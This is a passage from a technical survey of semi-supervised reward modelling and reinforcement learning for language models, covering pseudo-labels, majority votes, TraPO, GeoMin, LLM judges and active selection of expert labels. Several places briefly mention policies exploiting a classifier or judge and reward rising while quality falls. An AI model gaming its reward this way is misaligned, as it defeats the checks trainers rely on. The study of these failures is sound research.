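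Human labels are most useful for those close calls. Pace and colleagues found that filtering pseudo-labels by confidence helped, whereas earlier researchers found that filtering human labels that way hurt. Pace and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that a person's judgment of a close pair gives the reward model new information, while the model's own guess does not. A trainer can also leave pseudo-labels out of the reward model's training data altogether.

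### Self-training in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods add other protections. Lee and colleagues train the language model without a separate reward model, and their unlabeled data are single responses instead of pairs. Each unlabeled response gets a "good" or "bad" pseudo-label depending on whether its score is above a threshold. They keep adjusting this threshold to fit the human comparisons. At first, only the human comparisons count. Their weight then falls toward their share of the data, so that pseudo-labels matter more once the model is better at telling good responses from bad.

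With 611 human comparisons and 20,786 unlabeled responses, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The method of He and colleagues reached 14.9% with the same number of comparisons. On Llama3-8B, however, the two methods tied at about 15%, and the newer one did better only with ten times as many comparisons.

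Labeling single responses as good or bad is difficult because comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores. If the two responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0, both comparisons can be right, but with any threshold between 1 and 100, both responses to the first prompt are labeled good and both responses to the second bad. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labeled pair toward zero. It then converts scores to probabilities separately for each user, since people's tastes differ, and skips responses with uncertain labels.

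On two datasets, adding pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty. In another test, which used simulated users and deliberately flipped 20% of their labels, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the unlabeled responses came from the same language models as the labeled ones, but only 0.7 points when all the unlabeled responses came from other models. Xu and colleagues fit the conversion to the same comparisons that train the reward model, so the conversion could make a reward model that has memorized those comparisons look more reliable than it is.

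*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model without human labels. The model writes a critique of two responses before choosing one. It judges each pair eight times, and the pseudo-label combines these votes with the pair's pseudo-labels from earlier rounds. If the votes and earlier labels cancel out, the pair has no effect on training. Across five benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 for reinforcement learning on human labels and 71.7 for majority-vote labels. With the pseudo-labels alone, the model reached 72.2. The rest of the gain came from a bonus for critiques that resembled one another, which the run with human labels did not include. Checking for consistency also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

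The largest projects use machine labels to extend human ones. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trained on a million labeled comparisons, then ran three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 unlabeled examples. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people checked quality and guided language models that labeled data on a much larger scale. The project produced 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, and an 8-billion-parameter model that ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks.

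### Filtering reasoning with 200 labels

Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, applied the same idea to worked solutions instead of comparisons. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier to learn than writing one. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes solutions to 200 problems with known answers, which show whether each solution is right.
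2. A second copy of the model learns from these examples to label a solution "true" or "false."
3. The first copy writes solutions to about 100,000 problems without answers. The classifier discards those it considers false, and a filter keeps only the ones it is most certain about.
4. The first copy trains on the remaining solutions and the original 200 problems.

The filter measures certainty by entropy,

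$$h = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to each word or word fragment $v$ as its output. The entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one output. Filtering by entropy made the kept solutions much more accurate, while filtering by the probability of the chosen label hardly helped. If "true" and "false" were the only possible outputs, the two filters would rank solutions identically, so the difference must come from probability on other outputs. For example, if "true" has a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.33 when "false" has the rest and 0.79 when the rest is spread evenly over 100 other outputs. The second case may be a sign that the classifier is facing something unfamiliar.

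These are the results on math word problems for a model with half a billion parameters:

| Training data | Solutions added by the method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25.2% |
| 200 labeled problems | 0 | 26.6% |
| 200 labeled, no classifier | 100,000 | 25.6% |
| 200 labeled, classifier only | 34,731 | 27.4% |
| 200 labeled, classifier and entropy filter | 2,911 | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labeled problems | 0 | 30.6% |

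The method thus performed nearly as well as training on 15 times as many labels. On questions about images, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 54.1% with 200 labels and 54.5% with 2,000.

The saving is smaller if one also counts the 500 other math problems with known answers that Kato and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and where to set the filter. The comparison is then 700 labels against 3,500, a factor of five. The math test also had only 500 problems, so scores near 30% have a standard error of about 2 points. Still, training on the best 2,911 solutions gave much better results than training on 34,731 accepted ones, which agrees with the other evidence that a few reliable pseudo-labels are better than many doubtful ones. The experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show what would happen if a policy trained against the classifier and learned to exploit it.

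### From benchmark scores to better policies

A better reward model is useful only if it leads to a better policy, as it did in the experiments of He and colleagues. They used Gemma reward models to label training pairs for another language model, which scored 1.76 out of 10 on the chat test MT-Bench with the reward model trained only on visible labels and 2.29 with the self-trained one. Pace and colleagues found that policies trained with their method's reward model beat those trained with a reward model trained on all the human labels. Their results also suggest that accuracy on a fixed test can understate the benefit of self-training. When they repeated the method for several rounds, the gains in accuracy on human comparisons shrank, but the responses that the reward model selected from the policy's output kept getting better.

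Benchmark accuracy can also miss a failure. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with the first kept improving, while the same policy trained with the second got much worse, even though its reward kept rising. The second model more often made the right choice for the wrong reason, such as preferring a comforting reply because it had bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the first. Self-training can easily pass on this fault, because a pseudo-label records only the choice.

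Benchmarks also differ in how well they predict the policy's performance. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that their benchmark was a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, but a less complete guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning. Policies could do much worse if the reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy, whatever the reward model's score. To find out whether self-training has helped, a trainer should therefore train a policy with the new reward model and use some of the expert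 labels on that policy's responses.

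## Training reasoning models with few checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards normally needs a reference answer for every question, and in medicine or finance a specialist may have to supply it. The semi-supervised version uses reference answers for a small share of the questions and pseudo-labels generated by the model for the rest.

In this section, a label is a checked answer to one question. Unlike an inspector's score, which covers only one night of cleaning, a checked answer gives the true reward for every response the model writes to that question, so every episode on that question is labeled.

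### The hybrid reward

The model writes $G$ responses to each question, with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_G$. If $y$ is the reference answer, the reward for response $i$ is

$$R_i = \begin{cases}\mathbf{1}[a_i = y] & \text{if the question has a label,}\\ \mathbf{1}[a_i = \mathrm{maj}(a_1,\dots,a_G)] & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{maj}$ picks the most common answer. When the most common answer is right, the vote gives exactly the rewards that a label would have given.

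Suppose instead that the right answer to an unlabeled question is 15, and that eight responses give 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The vote picks 12. Subtracting the average reward of the group gives these advantages:

| Answer | Responses | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 2 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

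The update makes the wrong answer more common and the right one less common. If all eight responses eventually give 12 as the answer, every advantage is zero, so training on this question can no longer correct the mistake.

Other label-free methods reward the model for being confident, even when its answer is wrong. One rewards low entropy in the model's word predictions, and another, called self-certainty, rewards predictions that are far from a uniform distribution.

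Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes. The models improved at first and then got rapidly worse. The share of correct votes had been falling before the collapse. When the researchers left out the questions with wrong votes, performance stayed stable, which suggests those votes were the main cause. But they needed the true answers to know which questions to leave out.

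### Why adding labels may not help

If a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of the questions have labels, the hybrid reward for a response with true reward $r$ and vote reward $q$ is on average

$$f\,r + (1-f)\,q = r + (1-f)(q-r).$$

The hybrid reward fixes the vote's errors only on questions that have labels, so labeling 20% of the questions leaves 80% of the error. It relies on the model to apply what it learns from the labeled questions to the others, whereas the corrected reward cancels the vote's errors on average.

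Wang and colleagues tested this with 20% of the answers, chosen at random. These are average scores on six math benchmarks:

| Model | Votes alone | Votes and 20% labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 44.6 |

The labels made almost no difference, and training only on the labeled fifth of the questions worked better than adding the rest with their pseudo-labels. Wang and colleagues' own method selects which answers to check, but someone with a fixed set of labels can only choose which pseudo-labels to trust.

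### TraPO

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, proposed a way to make that choice in December 2025. They expected the model to learn a question with a correct pseudo-label at about the same pace as the labeled questions. Their method, TraPO, works as follows:

1. In every epoch, or pass through the questions, the model writes eight responses to each one. TraPO records the pass rate, which is the share of responses that match the reference answer or, without a label, the majority answer.
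2. During a warm-up of several epochs, only the labeled questions update the model.
3. After that, TraPO compares each unlabeled question's history of pass rates with the average history of the labeled questions.
4. It accepts the 10% of unlabeled questions with the most similar histories, plus any above a fixed threshold. The model trains on these with their majority answers, and their histories join the average.

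The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two histories,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}},$$

where $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the pass rates in epoch $j$. Suppose the labeled questions have average pass rates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 over four epochs:

| Unlabeled question | Pass rates | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement grows | 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.99 |
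| Five of eight agree every time | 0.625, 0.625, 0.625, 0.625 | 0.93 |
| Agreement falls | 0.75, 0.625, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.73 |

The second question could be the one where five responses wrongly said 12. The second and third questions both have similarities well above 0.4, the threshold that Yang and colleagues list for their main experiments. The threshold would therefore exclude very little on histories this short.

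Still, in the researchers' data, the model's accuracy was more than 40 percentage points higher on the most similar tenth of the unlabeled questions than on the least similar tenth. When they accepted 30% of the questions, the model's average math score was 41.8 if TraPO chose the questions and 39.7 if they were chosen at random.

With 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled questions, lengthening the warm-up from two epochs to eight also raised the average from 39.2 to 43.1. During the warm-up, the model is not yet rewarded for agreeing with itself, so agreement among its answers to an unlabeled question can grow only because of what it has learned from labeled ones.

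### Matching 45,000 labels

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had already specialized in mathematics. The table gives averages on six math benchmarks and three tests of general and scientific reasoning:

| Training | Labeled questions | Unlabeled questions | Math | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Self-certainty | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3 | 48.4 |
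| Labels alone | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Labels and votes, no selection | 1,000 | 3,000 | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| Labels alone | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| Labels alone | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5 | 57.3 |

Self-certainty had the highest math average of the four label-free methods. TraPO improved on training with labels alone by 3.2 points with 1,000 labels and by 2.5 points with 4,000. Adding unlabeled questions without selection didn't improve results, as Wang and colleagues also found.

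In the TraPO paper's results, the 4,000-label run beat the 45,000-label run on six of the nine benchmarks, not on all of them as the abstract says. It tied on Minerva and scored lower on AIME 2024 (24.3 to 25.1) and AMC (60.0 to 62.0). Its 0.1-point lead on the math average is effectively a tie, since the average varied by about 0.4 points in three repeat runs of the smaller experiment.

Matching the result from 45,000 labels is also less impressive than it might seem, because the first 1,000 labels raised the math average by 20.4 points and the next 44,000 added only 6.1. Training may have been too short to make full use of the additional labels. Yang and colleagues report that ordinary training on eight processors took about 25 hours with 4,000 questions and 57 hours with 45,000, so each question in the larger set got about a fifth as much time. They note that many passes over a small set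 can work better than a few passes over a large one.

They also used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint from each model's training run. This requires more labels, and it makes label-free methods look safer than they are, because a run that later collapses keeps its score from before the collapse.

### Other subjects and another model

In a harder test, the 1,000 labeled questions were all mathematical and the 1,000 unlabeled questions came from other subjects. TraPO averaged 41.0 on math and 56.9 on the other tests, compared with 41.9 and 57.8 when all 2,000 questions had labels. Adding the unlabeled questions without selection gave averages of 35.2 and 45.8, well below those from training on the 1,000 labeled math questions alone.

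Yang and colleagues repeated this test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from another developer. Label-free training collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving. But the gains were much smaller than with Qwen. The math average rose from 17.1 to 20.7 with TraPO, to 19.5 with the best label-free method and to 20.2 with labels on all 2,000 questions. The average on non-math tests fell from 21.1 to 18.5 with TraPO, and to 19.3 even with all the labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that TraPO suits models that already learn well from labeled data.

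### Qwen models improve even under random rewards

A model can improve in these experiments without learning anything from its rewards. In a 2025 study, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate that followed, random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained the same way improved little or got worse.

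The review describes three competing explanations:

- *Amplified habits.* GRPO limits, or "clips," how far one update can change the policy. This may strengthen whatever the model already does most, including Qwen's useful habit of reasoning in code.
- *Memorized problems.* Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training may make it easier for the model to recall answers it has seen.
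- *Model strength.* Some researchers consider the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains, and found improvements in strong models from other families as well.

Prompts may also explain part of the gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's math models are very sensitive to their prompts, and that one earlier experiment left out the usual request to put the final answer in a box. A model that starts with a low score for this reason can improve by learning the answer format.

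*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model on the same responses with the same random rewards, and one improved more than the other. The difference must have come from the models themselves, not from which responses happened to get a reward.

This makes the TraPO results harder to interpret, because the main model was the one Shao and colleagues used, and MATH-500 was one of the six math benchmarks. If much of the improvement would have happened with any reward, 1,000 labels will seem nearly as good as 45,000, and almost any method will seem to save labels.

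AIME 2025 is a better test, because the competition took place after the model's release and the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on it. With 1,000 labels, TraPO scored 13.8, compared with 13.5 for training on the labels alone. With 4,000 labels, the scores were 17.1 and 14.8. The test has only 30 problems, so even the larger difference is less than one problem. The comparison with randomly selected questions is stronger evidence for TraPO, because both runs used the same model and the same number of pseudo-labels.

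Using a newer Qwen model doesn't remove the concern. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen3-8B improved substantially when trained on incorrect rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not. Qwen3-8B did show weaker signs of memorization than Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

A run with meaningless rewards can measure the size of this effect. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for responses to which a separate language model assigned high probability. Judges preferred the trained model's responses to the original's 70.0% of the time with the best separate model, and 55.8% of the time with one whose weights were random. Since 50% would mean no improvement, about 6 of the 20 points gained did not depend on a meaningful reward.

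### Using the model's internal states

Several of the TraPO researchers tested it again in June 2026. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult math problems with labels for 10% of them:

| Training | Math | Other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Votes, no labels | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| Votes and 10% labels, no selection | 43.2 | 67.8 |
| TraPO | 43.8 | 67.2 |
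| GeoMin | 47.9 | 69.5 |
| All labels | 46.7 | 70.0 |

TraPO did barely better than accepting every vote. About 82% of the pseudo-labels it accepted were right, but it accepted only 12.3% of the correct votes. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to comparing each question's pass-rate history with an average one, because the pass rate on a single question can rise and fall even when the model is learning it well.

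Their new method, GeoMin, looks at the model's internal activations at the end of each response. During a first stage with only labeled questions, it learns which directions these activations tend to take after right and wrong responses. Let $\ell_i$ be positive if response $i$ looks more like the right ones and negative if it looks more like the wrong ones. The score for an unlabeled question is

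$$s = \frac{1}{G}\left(\sum_{\text{majority}} \ell_i - \sum_{\text{minority}} \ell_i\right).$$

In the earlier example, suppose the five responses with the answer 12 each have $\ell = -0.2$, the two with 15 each have $0.3$, and the one with 9 has $-0.1$. Then $s = (-1 - 0.6 + 0.1)/8 \approx -0.19$. The low score suggests that the majority is wrong, so GeoMin would probably leave the question out. Training changes the activations, so the method keeps updating its estimates from the labeled questions.

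GeoMin found 88.5% of the questions with correct votes, and 89.5% of the pseudo-labels it accepted were right. But most of its advantage over TraPO came from its training on the labeled questions. Training only on the labeled tenth, with extra weight on questions where right and wrong responses looked alike, gave a math average of 46.2, and adding the unlabeled questions raised it by 1.7 points. The extra weight may also help explain why GeoMin beat training on all the labels. With labels for only 1% of the questions, GeoMin averaged 44.2.

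### A stronger model as judge

A model's votes can't tell it anything that another model knows and it doesn't. In an April 2026 study, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, took the reward for unlabeled questions from a stronger language model. The judge reads a response and answers only "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. The reward depends on the probabilities of the two words,

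$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = \frac{\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})}{\tau},$$

and any score below a chosen threshold becomes zero. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the score responds to the judge's confidence. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the reward is 0.67 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.80 for $\tau = 0.5$. The judge generates just one word, so this takes much less computing than a written evaluation.

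The student learns from a weighted mixture of verified answers on labeled questions and the judge's scores on unlabeled ones. In one experiment, a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters learned from a judge with 9 billion. It had 919 competition problems with answers and about 14,000 without:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 16.5 | 11.5 |
| Verified answers alone | 10.7 | 15.1 | 11.0 |
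| Judge's scores alone | 15.5 | 18.3 | 13.0 |
| Both | 16.7 | 20.7 | 15.2 |

The judge contributed more than the labels did. Using both gave the highest scores on all three tests, but each test has 30 problems, and the gains over the judge alone amounted to less than one problem per test.

Labels helped most clearly by making training more stable. Shen and colleagues trained two older small models without labels on SVAMP, a set of grade-school word problems. In three of the four runs, accuracy collapsed while the proxy reward stayed high. None of the six runs that included verified answers collapsed.

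However, adding verified answers did not always raise the best score. On GSM8K, a model with 125 million parameters reached 30.5% with verified answers alone, 40.7% with the judge and a separate reward model, and 40.1% with all three. But the reward model was trained on solutions to GSM8K problems, so the 40.7% result still depended indirectly on labels.

The method also needs a judge that is more capable than the student. When Shen and colleagues trained a student with 6.7 billion parameters, close to the judge's 8 billion, the judge's scores raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 70.4%.

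### Fact-checking and generated questions

A majority vote works in any subject with short, comparable answers. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check factual claims by breaking them into smaller questions. It uses seven rewards, three of which require the correct verdict. For unlabeled claims, it treats the majority verdict as correct, which partly makes up for the missing label. Tasks without a short answer to vote on, such as essays, need a different source of feedback.

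Some methods generate the questions as well. In Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them. If a fraction $p$ of the answers agree with the majority, the question writer earns

$$1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for repetition. A question on which half the answers agree earns 1, and one on which they all agree earns nothing. The second copy then trains on questions of medium difficulty.

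The two copies can adapt to each other. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that performance on independent tests can stagnate or decline in such a loop. To reduce this risk, Yu and colleagues put up to five human-written examples in the question writer's prompt and included human examples in the other copy's training.

With Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score on nine benchmarks was 53.7 for an earlier method with no human data, 55.1 with about 2,300 human examples and 56.7 with about 11,600. General-Reasoner, which other researchers had trained on the full set of 232,000 examples, scored 56.0. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the 11,600 examples raised the average from 48.2 to 50.7, well below General-Reasoner's 54.3. General-Reasoner used a different training method, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the additional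 human examples.

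## Choosing when to ask the expert in language-model training

TraPO and GeoMin start with a fixed set of labeled questions and select which pseudo-labels to use. A trainer who can still request labels can also choose what the expert labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a label is usually one comparison between two responses to the same prompt. A language model can write many responses to each prompt, so the trainer can choose which two the expert compares. The trainer can also skip the expert on some prompts.

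Both choices depend on what the reward model has not yet learned. As in the theory of reinforcement learning with a penalty for each reward query, a label is worth requesting only if it could change what the agent does later.

### Doubt that a label can remove

Suppose a reward model is an ensemble with four members, and each member predicts the chance that the expert will prefer the first of two responses:

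| Pair of responses | Predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One clearly better | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Members disagree | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The expert would be equally likely to choose either option in the first pair, and would probably confirm what every member predicts for the second. Only a label on the third pair would show which members are right. Choosing the pair with the highest variance across members selects the third, while choosing pairs with an average prediction near 50% doesn't distinguish it from the first.

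Early tests of this idea gave conflicting results. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, chose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 human judgments of summaries. Choosing them by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed did no better than choosing at random. In a separate test with known answers, the correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the members were too similar because all started as copies of one language model. They also warned that a fixed pool may understate the benefit of choosing by disagreement, since newly written pairs could be more informative.

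In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) chose new pairs from 100 responses to each prompt and had a simulated human judge compare them. The highest-variance rule worked well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which draws two ensemble members at random and compares the response each one scores highest. The researchers suggest that the variance rule uses labels on responses already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance of random pairs with 30,000 labels. These experiments trained only the reward model, not the language model.

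### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In March 2026, the same Google DeepMind group trained both models together. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, repeat these steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the preference for every pair. The algorithm picks the pair whose predictions vary most, a rule the researchers call information-directed exploration.
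3. The judge chooses the better response in that pair.
4. The choices update the reward model, and the updated reward model trains the policy.

The 100 networks, called heads, all take the output of one shared language model as input, so they increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. Each head combines a fixed random network with a trained one. The random part makes the heads' predictions differ at first, and training brings the predictions together only where the labels constrain them.

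In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

The policy update for a response $y$, compared with another response $y'$ to the prompt $x$, is

$$\left(\hat P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

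along with a penalty for moving too far from a running average of recent policies. $\hat P$ is the reward model's predicted chance that the judge prefers $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. Without it, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate also dealt with the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

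Asghari and colleagues don't explain why the nudge works, but the formula suggests a reason. If $\hat P = 0.8$, the better response gets a weight of +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. This update widens the gap between the two, but both can still become less likely if the worse one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other text that nobody has judged. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the weights are +0.35 and −0.25, which adds a slight push toward both responses.

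### Better questions or fresher ones?

The experiments trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices judged the responses. The experiments measured success by win rate, the average chance that the reward model would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate of ordinary offline training with 200,000.

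That tenfold saving combines several changes, which the comparison of four algorithms partly separates:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original policy | Random |
| Periodic | Policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Policy updated after every 64 labels | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed | Policy updated after every 64 labels | Highest variance of 16 |

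All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did best. The last two rows differ mainly in how they choose the pair, so the gap between them measures the value of choosing better pairs. The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret because the online version also has the nudge and trains the policy on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, including responses to 64 extra unlabeled prompts per batch. The tenfold figure combines the effects of all these differences. The 2024 experiments give a cleaner estimate of the effect of pair choice alone, which is also about tenfold, but they used a fixed language model.

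The researchers also project a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each algorithm. A billion labels is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment. If the efficient method's 20,000 labels equal 200,000 offline ones, the projection requires its exponent $b$ to be about 2.2 times the offline one. With a ratio of 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The same simulated judge also supplied the labels and measured the win rate, so a policy that learned to exploit its mistakes would appear to improve.

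### When uncertain pairs make poor lessons

Other studies have found little or no benefit from choosing queries by uncertainty. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its selection rule favored prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then response pairs with a large difference in the reward implied by the policy. The rule gave no meaningful gain in win rate over random pairs, and each round of labeling and training took about 20 times as long. It did help one small model, Gemma-2B, avoid runs in which general abilities collapsed. The rule did not use an ensemble, so this is weak evidence against the DeepMind method. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), which studied expert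 feedback during training, also found no benefit from selecting samples by variance or disagreement.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested the highest-variance idea more directly, choosing pairs from responses by 30 language models. They used the labeled pairs both to train a policy with DPO and to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement in benchmark scores over the starting model:

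| Pair selection | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Probably good against probably bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. Choosing the most uncertain pairs therefore worked about as well as choosing at random for the reward model, and clearly worse for the policy. Two strong answers may be hard to rank, but a policy doesn't learn much from which one is slightly better.

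This may help explain the DeepMind result. Asghari and colleagues train the reward model on uncertain pairs, then train the policy partly on pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. DPO without a reward model has to use the same pairs for both purposes.

### AERO and vote entropy

Asghari and colleagues still ask for a label on every training prompt and leave choosing which prompts to label to future work. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) later took up that choice in *AERO* (Adaptive Ensemble-disagreement Routing for Oracle feedback). Their method sends prompts on which the ensemble disagrees to the expert and gives the rest pseudo-labels ("synthetic labels" in the paper).

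For each prompt, the policy writes 20 responses, and each of the reward model's 20 heads votes for its favorite. If a fraction $p_j$ of the heads vote for response $j$, the vote entropy is

$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

With five heads instead of 20, the possible results include:

| Votes | Vote entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 for one response | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.67 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 1.05 |
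| 5 different responses | 1.61 |

AERO then splits each batch into high and low scores with Otsu's method, which comes from image processing. It tries every cutoff and keeps the one that maximizes

$$w_0 w_1 (u_0 - u_1)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts below and above the cutoff, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average scores. For a batch of five prompts with scores of 0, 0, 0.50, 1.05 and 1.61, this is largest (0.32) when the cutoff falls between 0.50 and 1.05. The last two prompts go to the expert. The cutoff is relative, so some prompts go to the expert even if the heads mostly agree on all of them.

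When the heads disagree on a prompt, AERO picks one head at random, takes the response that head scores highest, and pairs it with the response for which the heads' comparison is most uncertain. For the other prompts, it picks the pair with the most confident average prediction and uses that prediction as the label. It skips pairs for which the heads typically predict close to even odds.

Expert labels train both the policy and the reward model, but pseudo-labels train only the policy. This rule prevents the confirmation bias of self-training, but the policy can still learn from wrong pseudo-labels. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 pseudo-labels against the simulated expert, and 76.4% were correct. In their main experiment, about 55% of the policy's training pairs had pseudo-labels. If the same accuracy held for all of these, about 13% of the policy's training pairs had wrong pseudo-labels.

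### What AERO saved

Singhal and colleagues trained three models with DPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward, played the expert. One of the methods they compared was SEA, from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, which combines online training with Thompson sampling. SEA also used pseudo-labels, on about 30% of prompts, but did not choose those prompts by disagreement. The table gives final length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge, with the number of expert labels in parentheses:

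| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) | 11.7 (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) | 15.3 (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA. Its win rate was clearly higher only on the Qwen model, and the 8B results come from single runs. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the 8B model trained with AERO had a style-corrected score of 17.2, barely above its 17.0 before training.

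Control runs sent the same share of prompts to the expert at random, to test whether vote entropy was responsible for the savings. AERO did better than random selection in all three paired runs, so it mattered which prompts got labels. Skipping near toss-ups helped only slightly, as did labeling with the average of the heads instead of one random head. Also sending low-confidence pairs to the expert raised the number of labels to about 38,000 without improving the results.

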